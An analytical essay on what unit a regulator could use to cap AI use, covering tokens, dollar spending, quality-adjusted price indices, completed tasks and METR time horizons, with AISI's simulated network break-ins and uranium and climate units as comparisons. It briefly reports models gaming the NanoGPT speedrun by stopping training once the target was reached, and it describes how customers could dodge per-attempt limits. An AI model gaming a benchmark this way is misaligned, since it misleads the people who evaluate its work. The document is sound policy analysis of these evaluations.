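On exam questions and medical conversations, splitting the tokens across several short attempts helps even when the total is small. On programming and mathematics, one long attempt is better until the total reaches several million tokens, because a short attempt ends before the model has made much progress. The newest models benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt, even at a total of 10 million tokens, but the test had only 12 problems, so the differences could be due to chance.

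The researchers did not run this comparison on the hacking exercises. Hacking seems closer to programming than to answering exam questions, because each step depends on what the model has already done to the system. So a customer attacking a difficult target would probably do better with one long attempt, unless the allowance was very large.

The same total also achieves much more when a customer spreads it over many tasks. On FrontierMath, the average model solved about 63% of problems with 10 million tokens each and roughly 51% with 1 million each. Ten million tokens would therefore solve about five problems if split evenly across ten, or give about a 63% chance of solving one if spent on it alone. That difference matters a lot to someone who wants to break into any poorly defended company, but much less to someone who has chosen a particular target.

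A regulator could try to account for this by limiting the tokens in each attempt as well as the yearly total, but customers could easily get around the per-attempt limit because they largely decide where one attempt ends and the next begins. The study's software carried work forward by summarising the conversation each time it passed 130,000 tokens. A customer could save a similar summary and start a new attempt from it, perhaps under another account. Adding up tokens across accounts would count the extra use, but the total would not show whether the customer had made ten fresh starts or continued a single attack.

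## Can price measure use if it is adjusted for quality?

Measuring use in dollars avoids several of the problems with tokens. An invoice combines cached text, new input, reasoning and visible answers into one total, and it includes paid extras, such as web searches, that a token count leaves out. Spending can be added across months, models and suppliers, and companies already record it for accounting.

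However, the same sum can buy very different amounts of AI even on a single day. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of usage data from Microsoft and the AI marketplace OpenRouter, found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence, so a customer could get about ten times as much use from an open model for the same money. Large customers negotiate private discounts, and a firm that runs an open model on its own chips doesn't pay by the token. A supplier could also help its customers stay under a limit by cutting prices.

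A regulator could deal with the discounts by valuing everyone's use at published prices, but a dollar would still buy more each year.

### How quickly a spending limit loosens

In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall in price (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). A budget of $10,000 would have paid for about 33,000 questions on the first model and 24 million on the second.

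This is an extreme case. *The Price of Progress* estimates a more typical rate, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The researchers collected token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and took the cheapest supplier's price for each model. They calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on it. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

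They then fitted the equation

log(cost of test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost for models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

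The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a careful buyer would not choose it:

| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Open models only | Open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
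| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | too few models | too few models |

The researchers summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software-engineering result comes from only 13 observations, and its interval is wide enough that the cost may not have fallen at all.

The last two columns help explain the fall. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Comparing all models with open ones suggests that shrinking profit margins account for part of the fall, especially in mathematics. Hardware of a given performance also gets about 30% cheaper each year. The remaining fall, about 3× a year, comes from better algorithms, which here include better training data.

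That last factor would loosen a FLOP limit too, but a dollar limit would loosen faster because cheaper hardware and thinner margins also let each dollar buy more computation.

### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of reaching the record score rises, because the record keeps rising. *The Price of Progress* gives the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the cost of the record score rises tenfold.

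Suppose a test run at the record score costs $100, so a $10,000 limit covers 100 runs. If the cost of reaching a given score has fallen to a fifth a year later, a run at the same score costs $20 and the limit covers 500 runs. If the cost of the best performance has tripled by then, a run at the new record score costs $300 and the limit covers 33 runs.

So a fixed spending limit gets looser for existing abilities and stricter for the newest ones. As with training thresholds, whether the regulator should lower or raise the limit depends on which abilities the rule is meant to restrict.

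The effect of a spending limit on capability also depends on the subject. Holding the cost of the test constant slowed improvement over time by about half on the science test, but by less than a fifth on mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that those two subjects gained more from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

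### Why other estimates are higher

In 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI found much faster price falls, ranging from 9× to 900× a year with a median of 50×. For each of several performance levels on six tests, they listed the models that reached the level at a lower price per token than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithms of those prices. For example, GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted line gives a fall of 40× a year, while the first and last prices alone would give about 27×.

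*The Price of Progress* offers three reasons for its lower figures. It measures the cost of running a whole test, which accounts for newer models using more tokens. It leaves out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. It also has almost ten times as many models per test.

Small samples probably explain more of the gap than token use or timing does. The 900× figure comes from four models released over seven months. Cottier and his colleagues left reasoning models out of their price comparison because those models use so many tokens. They also checked six trends against the cost of whole tests, and the largest difference was between 400× and 200× a year. Timing seems to work in the opposite direction, because their median rose from 50× to 200× when they dropped the data from before 2024.

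Roodman and Bye's newer estimate for Epoch AI is closer to *The Price of Progress*. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests falls 13× a year on average. It falls 75× a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7× a year after two years. One explanation they suggest is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* shows a similar pattern, with costs falling 31× a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

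This is awkward for a regulator, who would probably impose a limit while a dangerous ability is new, which is when its price is falling fastest.

### How statisticians hold quality constant

Statistical agencies had the same problem with computers. If the average computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, the price of computing has fallen. Agencies commonly handle this by tracking the prices of individual products or by estimating how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed.

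A matched-model index follows the price of each product from one period to the next. It compares like with like, but a new product cannot affect it until the second period in which it is on sale. A hedonic index uses a regression to separate the effect of quality on price from the effect of time. In its simplest form, the equation is

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

where β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and δ is a separate number for each period. The change in δ is the change in price at constant quality.

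Four invented models show how much the choice of method matters:

| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| C | 1 | not yet on sale | $2.50 |
| D | 2 | not yet on sale | $5 |

Only A and B are on sale in both years and neither changes in price, so a matched-model index doesn't change. The hedonic regression uses all the prices. In both years the price doubles with each extra point of capability, but the typical price of a model with capability 2, averaged in logarithms, falls from $10 to $7.07, so the hedonic index falls by 29%. A buyer who always takes the cheapest model at a given capability level, however, pays 50% less.

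A customer trying to get the most out of a spending limit would behave like that last buyer. A hedonic index covers the whole market, including models that this customer would ignore, so a regulator who used one to adjust the limit would probably cut it too little.

### A quality-adjusted index for AI

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates both kinds of index for AI models that process text and code. It uses 21,024 published prices for 3,208 models from 86 suppliers, and estimates capability from 4,605 test scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). The main hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89).

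The average price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. But the models also became more capable, and at the prices buyers paid for capability, that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index. There was no fall from January to July 2026. If a regulator had cut spending limits at the start of 2026 to match the previous year's trend, customers would have been able to use less, because by this measure prices did not fall to offset the cut.

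The gap between these estimates would have large effects on a spending limit. The table shows how much AI a fixed $10,000 would buy after three years, valued at first-year prices, if each rate continued:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 1.07× | $12,300 |
| Zhu, hedonic | 1.67× | $46,000 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5–10× | $1.25–10 million |
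| Roodman and Bye | 13× | $22 million |
| Epoch AI, median | 50× | $1.25 billion |

Roodman and Bye's figures suggest that the higher rates are unlikely to last that long for any one level of performance. Zhu's results differ from the others partly because Zhu averaged over the whole market instead of following the cheapest models. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to what the other studies did. That price fell by a factor of only about 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median, and 2.3 for models in the top quarter. The studies used different periods and performance levels, but it isn't clear that this explains the rest of the gap.

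Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which would be more useful to a regulator. To do this, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the method and the months covered, the result ranged from a fall of 0.58 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval included zero. Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's newer study. The price per task may well have fallen, but these data are not enough to establish that, and Zhu withdrew a claim about it made in an earlier version.

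### How test scores become a capability scale

A hedonic index needs a number for each model's capability, although no single test covers every model. Zhu used item-response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams. It assumes that

logit(score) = a × (θ − d)

plus a random error, where θ is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose θ is 1. On a test with a difficulty of 0 and an a of 1, the logit is 1 and the expected score is 73%. If the difficulty is 2, the expected score drops to 27%. A computer finds the values of θ, a and d that best fit all the scores together.

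Older and newer models often take different tests, so putting them on one scale requires some tests that both have taken. Zhu used ten of these, called anchors, which enough models from before and after July 2024 had taken. If an anchor's questions were in newer models' training data, those models' scores on it will be too high, and the scale will exaggerate how much models have improved. Zhu could check nine anchors for signs of this contamination. Six gave results that depended on a model's release year in a way that its capability did not explain. Contamination is a plausible cause, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

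Removing those six anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the distances between the models, which a price index depends on. In one version of the calculation, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much with the anchors and 1.6 times as much without them. Improvements in capability therefore had less effect on the index, and its yearly fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38.

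Zhu tried three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates. The yearly fall ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 with all ten anchors and from 0.34 to 0.38 without the six suspect ones. After three years, a regulator using the lowest figure would have cut a spending limit to about a third, and one using the highest to about a fourteenth. The two regulators would still agree almost perfectly on which models were better, so the capability scale, like the Mohs scale of hardness, ranks things more reliably than it measures the differences between them.

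### General quality and one dangerous ability

Even a reliable price index adjusted for general quality could be the wrong correction for a limit on hacking. If developers made their models much better at translation and medical advice but no better at hacking, the index would fall, and the regulator would cut every security firm's allowance for no good reason. If the models improved only at hacking, the index would hardly move.

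The break-ins at Zero Energy show that the price of a specific ability can fall faster than Zhu's main index. A $10,000 limit would pay for about 23 break-ins with GPT-6 Astra. If the regulator cut the limit by 40%, a full year's fall on that index, the remaining $6,000 would still pay for 35 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier change, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, is even harder to correct for, because Sol failed at the break-ins and so there is no earlier price to compare with.

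The case for a general index is that abilities tend to improve together. Zhu found that the anchor tests mostly rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.81 between pairs of tests. But a model's overall capability barely predicted its rank on chess puzzles (a correlation of 0.098). Prices also fall at different speeds across tests. Roodman and Bye found that they fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. None of their five tests covered hacking.

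A general index would still be better than a dollar threshold left unchanged for years, and it might be good enough to decide which heavy users should file reports. For a quota on hacking, the regulator would want an index based on hacking tests. The hedonic method doesn't rule this out, but Zhu had scores for 782 models, while the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises covered only ten. The price of a restricted model may also depend more on how its developer treats a few approved customers than on competition.

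With enough hacking tests, the regulator might not need a price index. If the tests gave the average cost of a successful attack using each model, the regulator could estimate the number of attacks a customer had carried out by dividing the customer's spending by that cost. The limit might as well then be a number of attacks, with spending used only to estimate it.

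## Can completed tasks serve as the unit?

A regulator could limit what customers accomplish with a model instead of what they spend on it. A security firm's licence might let it break into 20 client networks a year. If the firm switched to a model that did each break-in for a tenth of the price, its bill would fall, but it could still break into only 20 networks. A completed task would remain the same unit even if better algorithms, faster chips or price cuts changed its cost.

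Counting completed tasks solves the worst problem with FLOP, tokens and dollars, but it makes the limit harder to enforce. A supplier can cut off a customer who has used up a token allowance, but it can't easily stop a customer limited to 20 break-ins from carrying out a 21st, because it learns of a break-in only afterwards, if at all. To step in earlier, the supplier would have to estimate how many more break-ins the customer could carry out with a given amount of money, which depends on how well the model does the task at each level of spending.

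### Six measures from two curves

A note by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, derives the main measures of an AI agent's ability from two curves. The curve s_A(x) gives the agent's score on a task after spending x, and s_H(x) gives a person's score after spending the same amount. The score can be a probability of success, and x can be money, tokens or time, as long as both curves measure x in the same way.

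Here are invented curves for one task, breaking into a particular practice network. The human expert charges $100 an hour, and each attempt uses its whole budget.

| Spending on one attempt | Old model | New model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| $200 | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| $400 | 25% | 60% | 10% |
| $800 | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| $1,600 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| $3,200 | 25% | 80% | 80% |
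| $6,400 | 25% | 80% | 90% |

The old model soon gets stuck, while the new one stays ahead of the expert until the budget reaches $3,200. Each measure summarises these curves differently:

| Measure | Definition | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s_A(x) for a chosen x, here $400 | 25% | 60% |
| Spending at fixed score | The smallest x that gives a chosen score, here 50% | Never reaches it | $200 |
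| Cost per success | Cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, here with $200 attempts | $1,000 | $400 |
| 50% time horizon | Human working time of the tasks that the model completes half the time, here with $200 attempts | Under 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest x at which the model does at least as well as a person | $800 | $3,200 |
| Human-relative cost | A person's spending for a chosen score divided by the model's, here at 50% | Undefined | 8 |

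The time horizons rest on the assumptions that experts typically need 16 hours for this task and that each model does about as well on other tasks of that length as it does on this one.

All six measure a model rather than its use, but dividing a customer's spending by the cost per success gives a number of completed tasks. A firm that spent $10,000 on $200 attempts would break in about 10 times with the old model and 25 times with the new one. The count also depends on how much the firm spends on each attempt. With $100 attempts, the new model's cost per success drops to $250 and the firm could break in 40 times, while the old model's cost stays at $1,000.

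Cost per success also assumes that a customer who fails can try again with the same chance of success, which often isn't true. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average cost per success would overstate the cost of the tasks GPT-5 always completed and would be meaningless for those it always failed.

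A regulator could also credit each completed task with the time it would take a human expert, so that 25 break-ins that would each take an expert 16 hours would count as 400 hours of work. These hours could be added together, but the total would not show how hard the individual tasks were. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them, whereas a thousand-hour task can't easily be divided.

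### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, now one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR first finds out how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

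Each model then attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are the best-fitting numbers for that model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). If t is in hours, α is 4 and β is 1, the horizon is 16 hours. The same model would succeed on 73% of 8-hour tasks and 27% of 32-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 6 hours. These hours measure how hard the tasks are for people, and the models usually finish much sooner.

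GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

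METR published its next update that November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

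The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors of that size would be too large for most quotas.

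Human hours also measure difficulty unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who weighted tasks by human hours would count a 30-minute task 15 times as heavily as a 2-minute one. That weighting could be reasonable for measuring the labour customers save, which is a poor guide to danger.

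### When the horizons stop working

Testers need tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. If the model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate that length precisely. The same thing happened with a separate set of tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did so well on them that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

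Time horizons also depend on how many tokens the testers allow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a time horizon for hacking at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. METR quotes AISI as explaining that without the token limit, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate." The published horizon therefore understates what a customer with a higher token limit could do.

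The expenditure horizon partly avoids this problem because it uses the whole spending curve. In July, METR (2026) tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on how long two leading contestants said their improvements had taken. It then let six models work on the speedrun with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 kept up with people until it had spent $3,300, and GPT-5.5 until it had spent $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their programs.

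These results depend heavily on the human estimate. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a person could achieve a 1% speed-up for $1,000, but $14,400 if it took $10,000. METR argues that the ranking of the models stays roughly the same, which is enough for comparing them but not for setting a limit in dollars.

The contest also shows why somebody has to check work before counting it as complete. One trick the models used was to stop training as soon as the program reached the target, which is too fragile to be a real improvement. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were good enough to accept.

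The expenditure horizon will be undefined once models outperform people at every budget. Suppose a third model broke into the practice network half the time for $10, and the expert never caught up however much both of them spent. Human-relative cost could still be calculated, as $1,600 divided by $10, or 160, but it also needs a task that people can do at a known cost.

Counting completed tasks doesn't require comparing models with people. The count also remains useful when every model can do the task, just as a kilometre is still a good unit of distance although every car can drive one. A test that all models pass can't rank them, but a regulator can still count how often customers use the models to do the task. The count would miss harder tasks that only the newest models can do, so somebody would have to keep adding to the list of counted tasks.

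### Break-ins at simulated companies

AISI's tests on simulated company networks are the closest thing so far to a unit of dangerous use. One of these networks, The Last Ones, is older than Zero Energy, small and weakly defended. Taking it over involves 32 steps, from scouting the network to gaining full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

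*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If each attempt cost the same as before, the cost per success would have halved.

The comparison between models depends heavily on what counts as a task. In ten attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview would complete about 220 steps and 3 takeovers, and Opus 4.6 about 160 steps and no takeovers. A limit on takeovers would never affect a customer using Opus 4.6, however far into the network the model got. Customers could also keep their count at zero by using a model for the first 31 steps and doing the last one by hand. Counting steps would prevent this, but it would give scouting a network the same weight as seizing control of it.

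GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the newer network, in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

All 12 completed runs succeeded, so the cost per success is the cost of a typical run. The true success rate could be lower than 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But even at that rate, the cost per success would be only about $215. This uncertainty is much smaller than the gaps between estimates of algorithmic progress or of falling prices.

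There is no estimate of how long a human attacker would take on Zero Energy. Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run, about five hours, with the five months that people had spent on the network, but Thesis9 points out that those people were building it.

Break-ins at Zero Energy can be counted, and so can takeovers of The Last Ones, but the two counts can't be combined into one measure because AISI cannot put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is. Labels such as "easy" and "hard" may not help much. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on slightly more of the hard challenges (39%) than the medium ones (30%). It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and none from the top level, called elite. Its lead over Sol also varied, from 4.5 times Sol's success rate on the easy challenges to twice on the medium ones.

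A break-in at a real company might cost more or less than $168. Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. No staff were watching it, so the models never had to hide. AISI noted that models in its earlier networks were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. A model that had to avoid those alerts might need many more attempts or fail altogether.

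### Why the same task can be more or less dangerous

If AISI keeps Zero Energy exactly as it is, a break-in there would mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2026, as a stable unit requires. But if 600 out of 1,000 real companies have weaker defences than Zero Energy now, and only 60 do in 2030, the ability to break into Zero Energy would give an attacker access to a tenth as many companies. Defences may well improve, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's result by telling organisations to act now.

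The regulator could replace the test network every few years with one that resembled current companies, instead of raising the limit as defences improved. But then a break-in in 2030 would be a different unit from one in 2026. OpenAI faces a similar choice with its "Critical" rating for hacking ability, which depends on what a model can do to "hardened" targets. If companies become better protected, a target that counts as hardened today may not count later, and a model could lose the rating without changing.

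Counting break-ins at real companies would adjust for this automatically, because better defences would mean fewer successes. But the cost of a unit would then depend on the victim. A customer who chose weakly protected targets would use up the allowance for much less money than one who chose banks, and might do much less harm with each break-in.

The danger also depends on what the user could have done without the model, so researchers try to measure uplift. In the invented example, an expert with $1,600 breaks in 50% of the time alone and the new model succeeds 75% of the time, a gain of 25 percentage points. For a novice who would never succeed alone, the gain is 75 points, but both users would use up one unit of their allowance per break-in.

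Each success costs $3,200 of an expert's working time if the attempts last 16 hours, and $400 with the new model. An organisation that can already hire experts saves $2,800 per break-in, while a criminal who can't hire any gains an ability they couldn't otherwise have bought. A list of completed tasks can't show this difference, because both break into the same network.

Uplift is hard to measure even for legitimate work. METR's NanoGPT report cites a finding by Anthropic that its engineers added eight times as many lines of code with Mythos Preview. Self-reported estimates were lower, at about 4× for Mythos Preview and about 2× in a METR study, and both came with strong warnings. Lines of code are the easiest of these to count but probably the worst guide to what the engineers achieved. In at least one earlier experiment, people with AI help did worse than people without it. Tests of a model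 working alone can overstate uplift if people use the model badly, or understate it if a person and a model do better together than either would alone.

Harmless and harmful tasks can also be identical up to the last step. A security firm that breaks into a client's network does what a criminal would do, but with the client's permission, and then tells the client what to fix. For this reason, AISI calls hacking skills dual-use. If the firm breaks into 20 networks in a year, the count measures both how much protection it has sold and how much dangerous ability it has used. A regulator would need to see the firm's contracts to know which break-ins had permission. It would presumably allow none without permission, so a quota makes sense only for the legitimate ones, to limit the damage if a firm turned out to be dishonest or lost control of its account.

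### Why biology is harder to count

Completed tasks are fairly easy to count in hacking because a computer can check whether an attack worked. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs at Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total, based on the median, and left little doubt about the result. Models look weaker when a person has to judge the work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

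In biology, one of the main worries is that a model could help an unskilled person do laboratory work that now takes a specialist. The model can't finish this task by itself, because a person has to do the work by hand, perhaps over several weeks. Researchers can't let volunteers make a real weapon to see whether they succeed. They can watch people do similar work with harmless materials, or ask experts to grade written plans, but a plan the experts rate highly may still fail in the laboratory.

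To measure uplift, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task with either the model or only an internet search, then compare how many complete it. Suppose each group has 75 people, and 4 succeed without the model and 8 with it. The model appears to double the success rate, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. A much larger trial would give a clearer answer, but it would take longer, and developers might replace the model before the trial ended.

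Even if completed tasks could be defined precisely, the regulator could not use them as the unit for biological weapons. A hacking quota can allow 20 break-ins a year because most of them are useful, but nobody would set a quota for biological weapons above zero. The regulator would have to count earlier steps, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed, and most people who take those steps are doing ordinary research.

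## Can a revised conversion table keep a unit stable?

A regulator can't simply add up tokens from different models, because a token on one model may accomplish ten times as much as a token on another. But the regulator could publish a table of conversion factors and revise it as models change. Two older fields had a similar problem. The uranium industry found a unit that needs no table, while climate policy has relied on a revised table since the 1990s.

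### How the uranium industry counts enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons need at least 90%. An enrichment plant separates its supply of uranium, called the feed, into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a larger amount of waste with less.

The industry measures this service in separative work units (SWU), which the physicist Paul Dirac introduced in 1941. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, gives the formula:

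SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x))

It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction.

Suppose a plant turns 10.3 kilograms of natural uranium into 1 kilogram at 5% and 9.3 kilograms of waste at 0.25%. V is 2.65 for the product, 5.96 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, so the plant has done

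2.65 + 9.3 × 5.96 − 10.3 × 4.87 = 7.9 SWU

The formula contains only masses and concentrations, so the result doesn't depend on the machinery. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, gaseous diffusion, the older method, took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, and modern centrifuges take about 50. Producing the kilogram in the example takes 7.9 SWU by either method, but almost 20,000 kilowatt-hours by diffusion and about 400 by centrifuge. A limit on electricity would have allowed 50 times as much enrichment once plants switched to centrifuges.

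Counting centrifuges would have worked badly too. *Another Dirac* (2010) estimates that the centrifuges Iran was using could each do at most about 5 SWU a year, and perhaps half that in practice, while the best modern ones could do over 100.

SWU also add up to the same total whether uranium is enriched in one step or two. Making 1 kilogram of weapons-grade uranium (90%) directly from natural uranium takes about 208 SWU, if the waste is again at 0.25%. A country could instead make 20.8 kilograms of reactor fuel at 5%, which takes 165 SWU, and then enrich that to 90%. The second step takes 43 more if the leftover uranium has the natural concentration and goes back into the feed, so the total is still 208. The value of the reactor fuel counts as output in the first step and as input in the second, so it cancels out. Hacking runs don't add up this way, since ten short runs may achieve none of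 what one long run would.

However, the same number of SWU can be much more dangerous in one country than in another. A country that already has the reactor fuel has done four-fifths of the enrichment work for a bomb, so inspectors need to know what material a plant starts with as well as how much work it can do.

People can use the SWU without agreeing on the theory behind it. Bernstein, a physicist, admits that he doesn't understand one step in the derivation of the value function that Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls gave in 1942. He also points out that the function describes the theoretical minimum of work, which is far below what a real machine needs. The enrichment company Urenco had still delivered 200 million SWU by May 2007. The market price fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in 2016 and rose to $92 in 2022, but the definition of a SWU did not change.

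All these plants sell the same service, and anyone with the right instruments can check the result. No comparable measurement of a computer network before and after an attack can show how much dangerous work a model did, so a unit of AI use would probably have to rely on conversion factors.

### How climate policy adds up different gases

Governments count greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent. They multiply the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is how much heat a tonne of it traps over a chosen period compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, revises these factors in its reports. Gillenwater (2010), in *What is a Global Warming Potential?*, lists the successive values for methane:

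| IPCC report | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | 7 |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 | not published |
| 2021 | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |

The 2021 report gives a slightly higher 100-year value, 29.8, for methane that leaks from fossil fuels, because that methane eventually turns into carbon dioxide that was not in the air before.

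Methane's 100-year factor rose by a third in 25 years, an error that would be acceptable for most quotas. The choice of period matters much more. Counting over 20 years instead of 100 almost triples the factor, because methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere. Estimates of how much heat each gas traps can't show how much the next 20 years should matter compared with the following 80. Nearly everyone uses 100 years by convention.

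Some critics think no single conversion factor can be right. A National Research Council report, quoted in a reader's comment on Gillenwater's article, calls the control of carbon dioxide and of short-lived pollutants "two separate control knobs." Cutting methane lowers peak warming, while carbon dioxide determines the climate for millennia, so cutting one doesn't really replace cutting the other.

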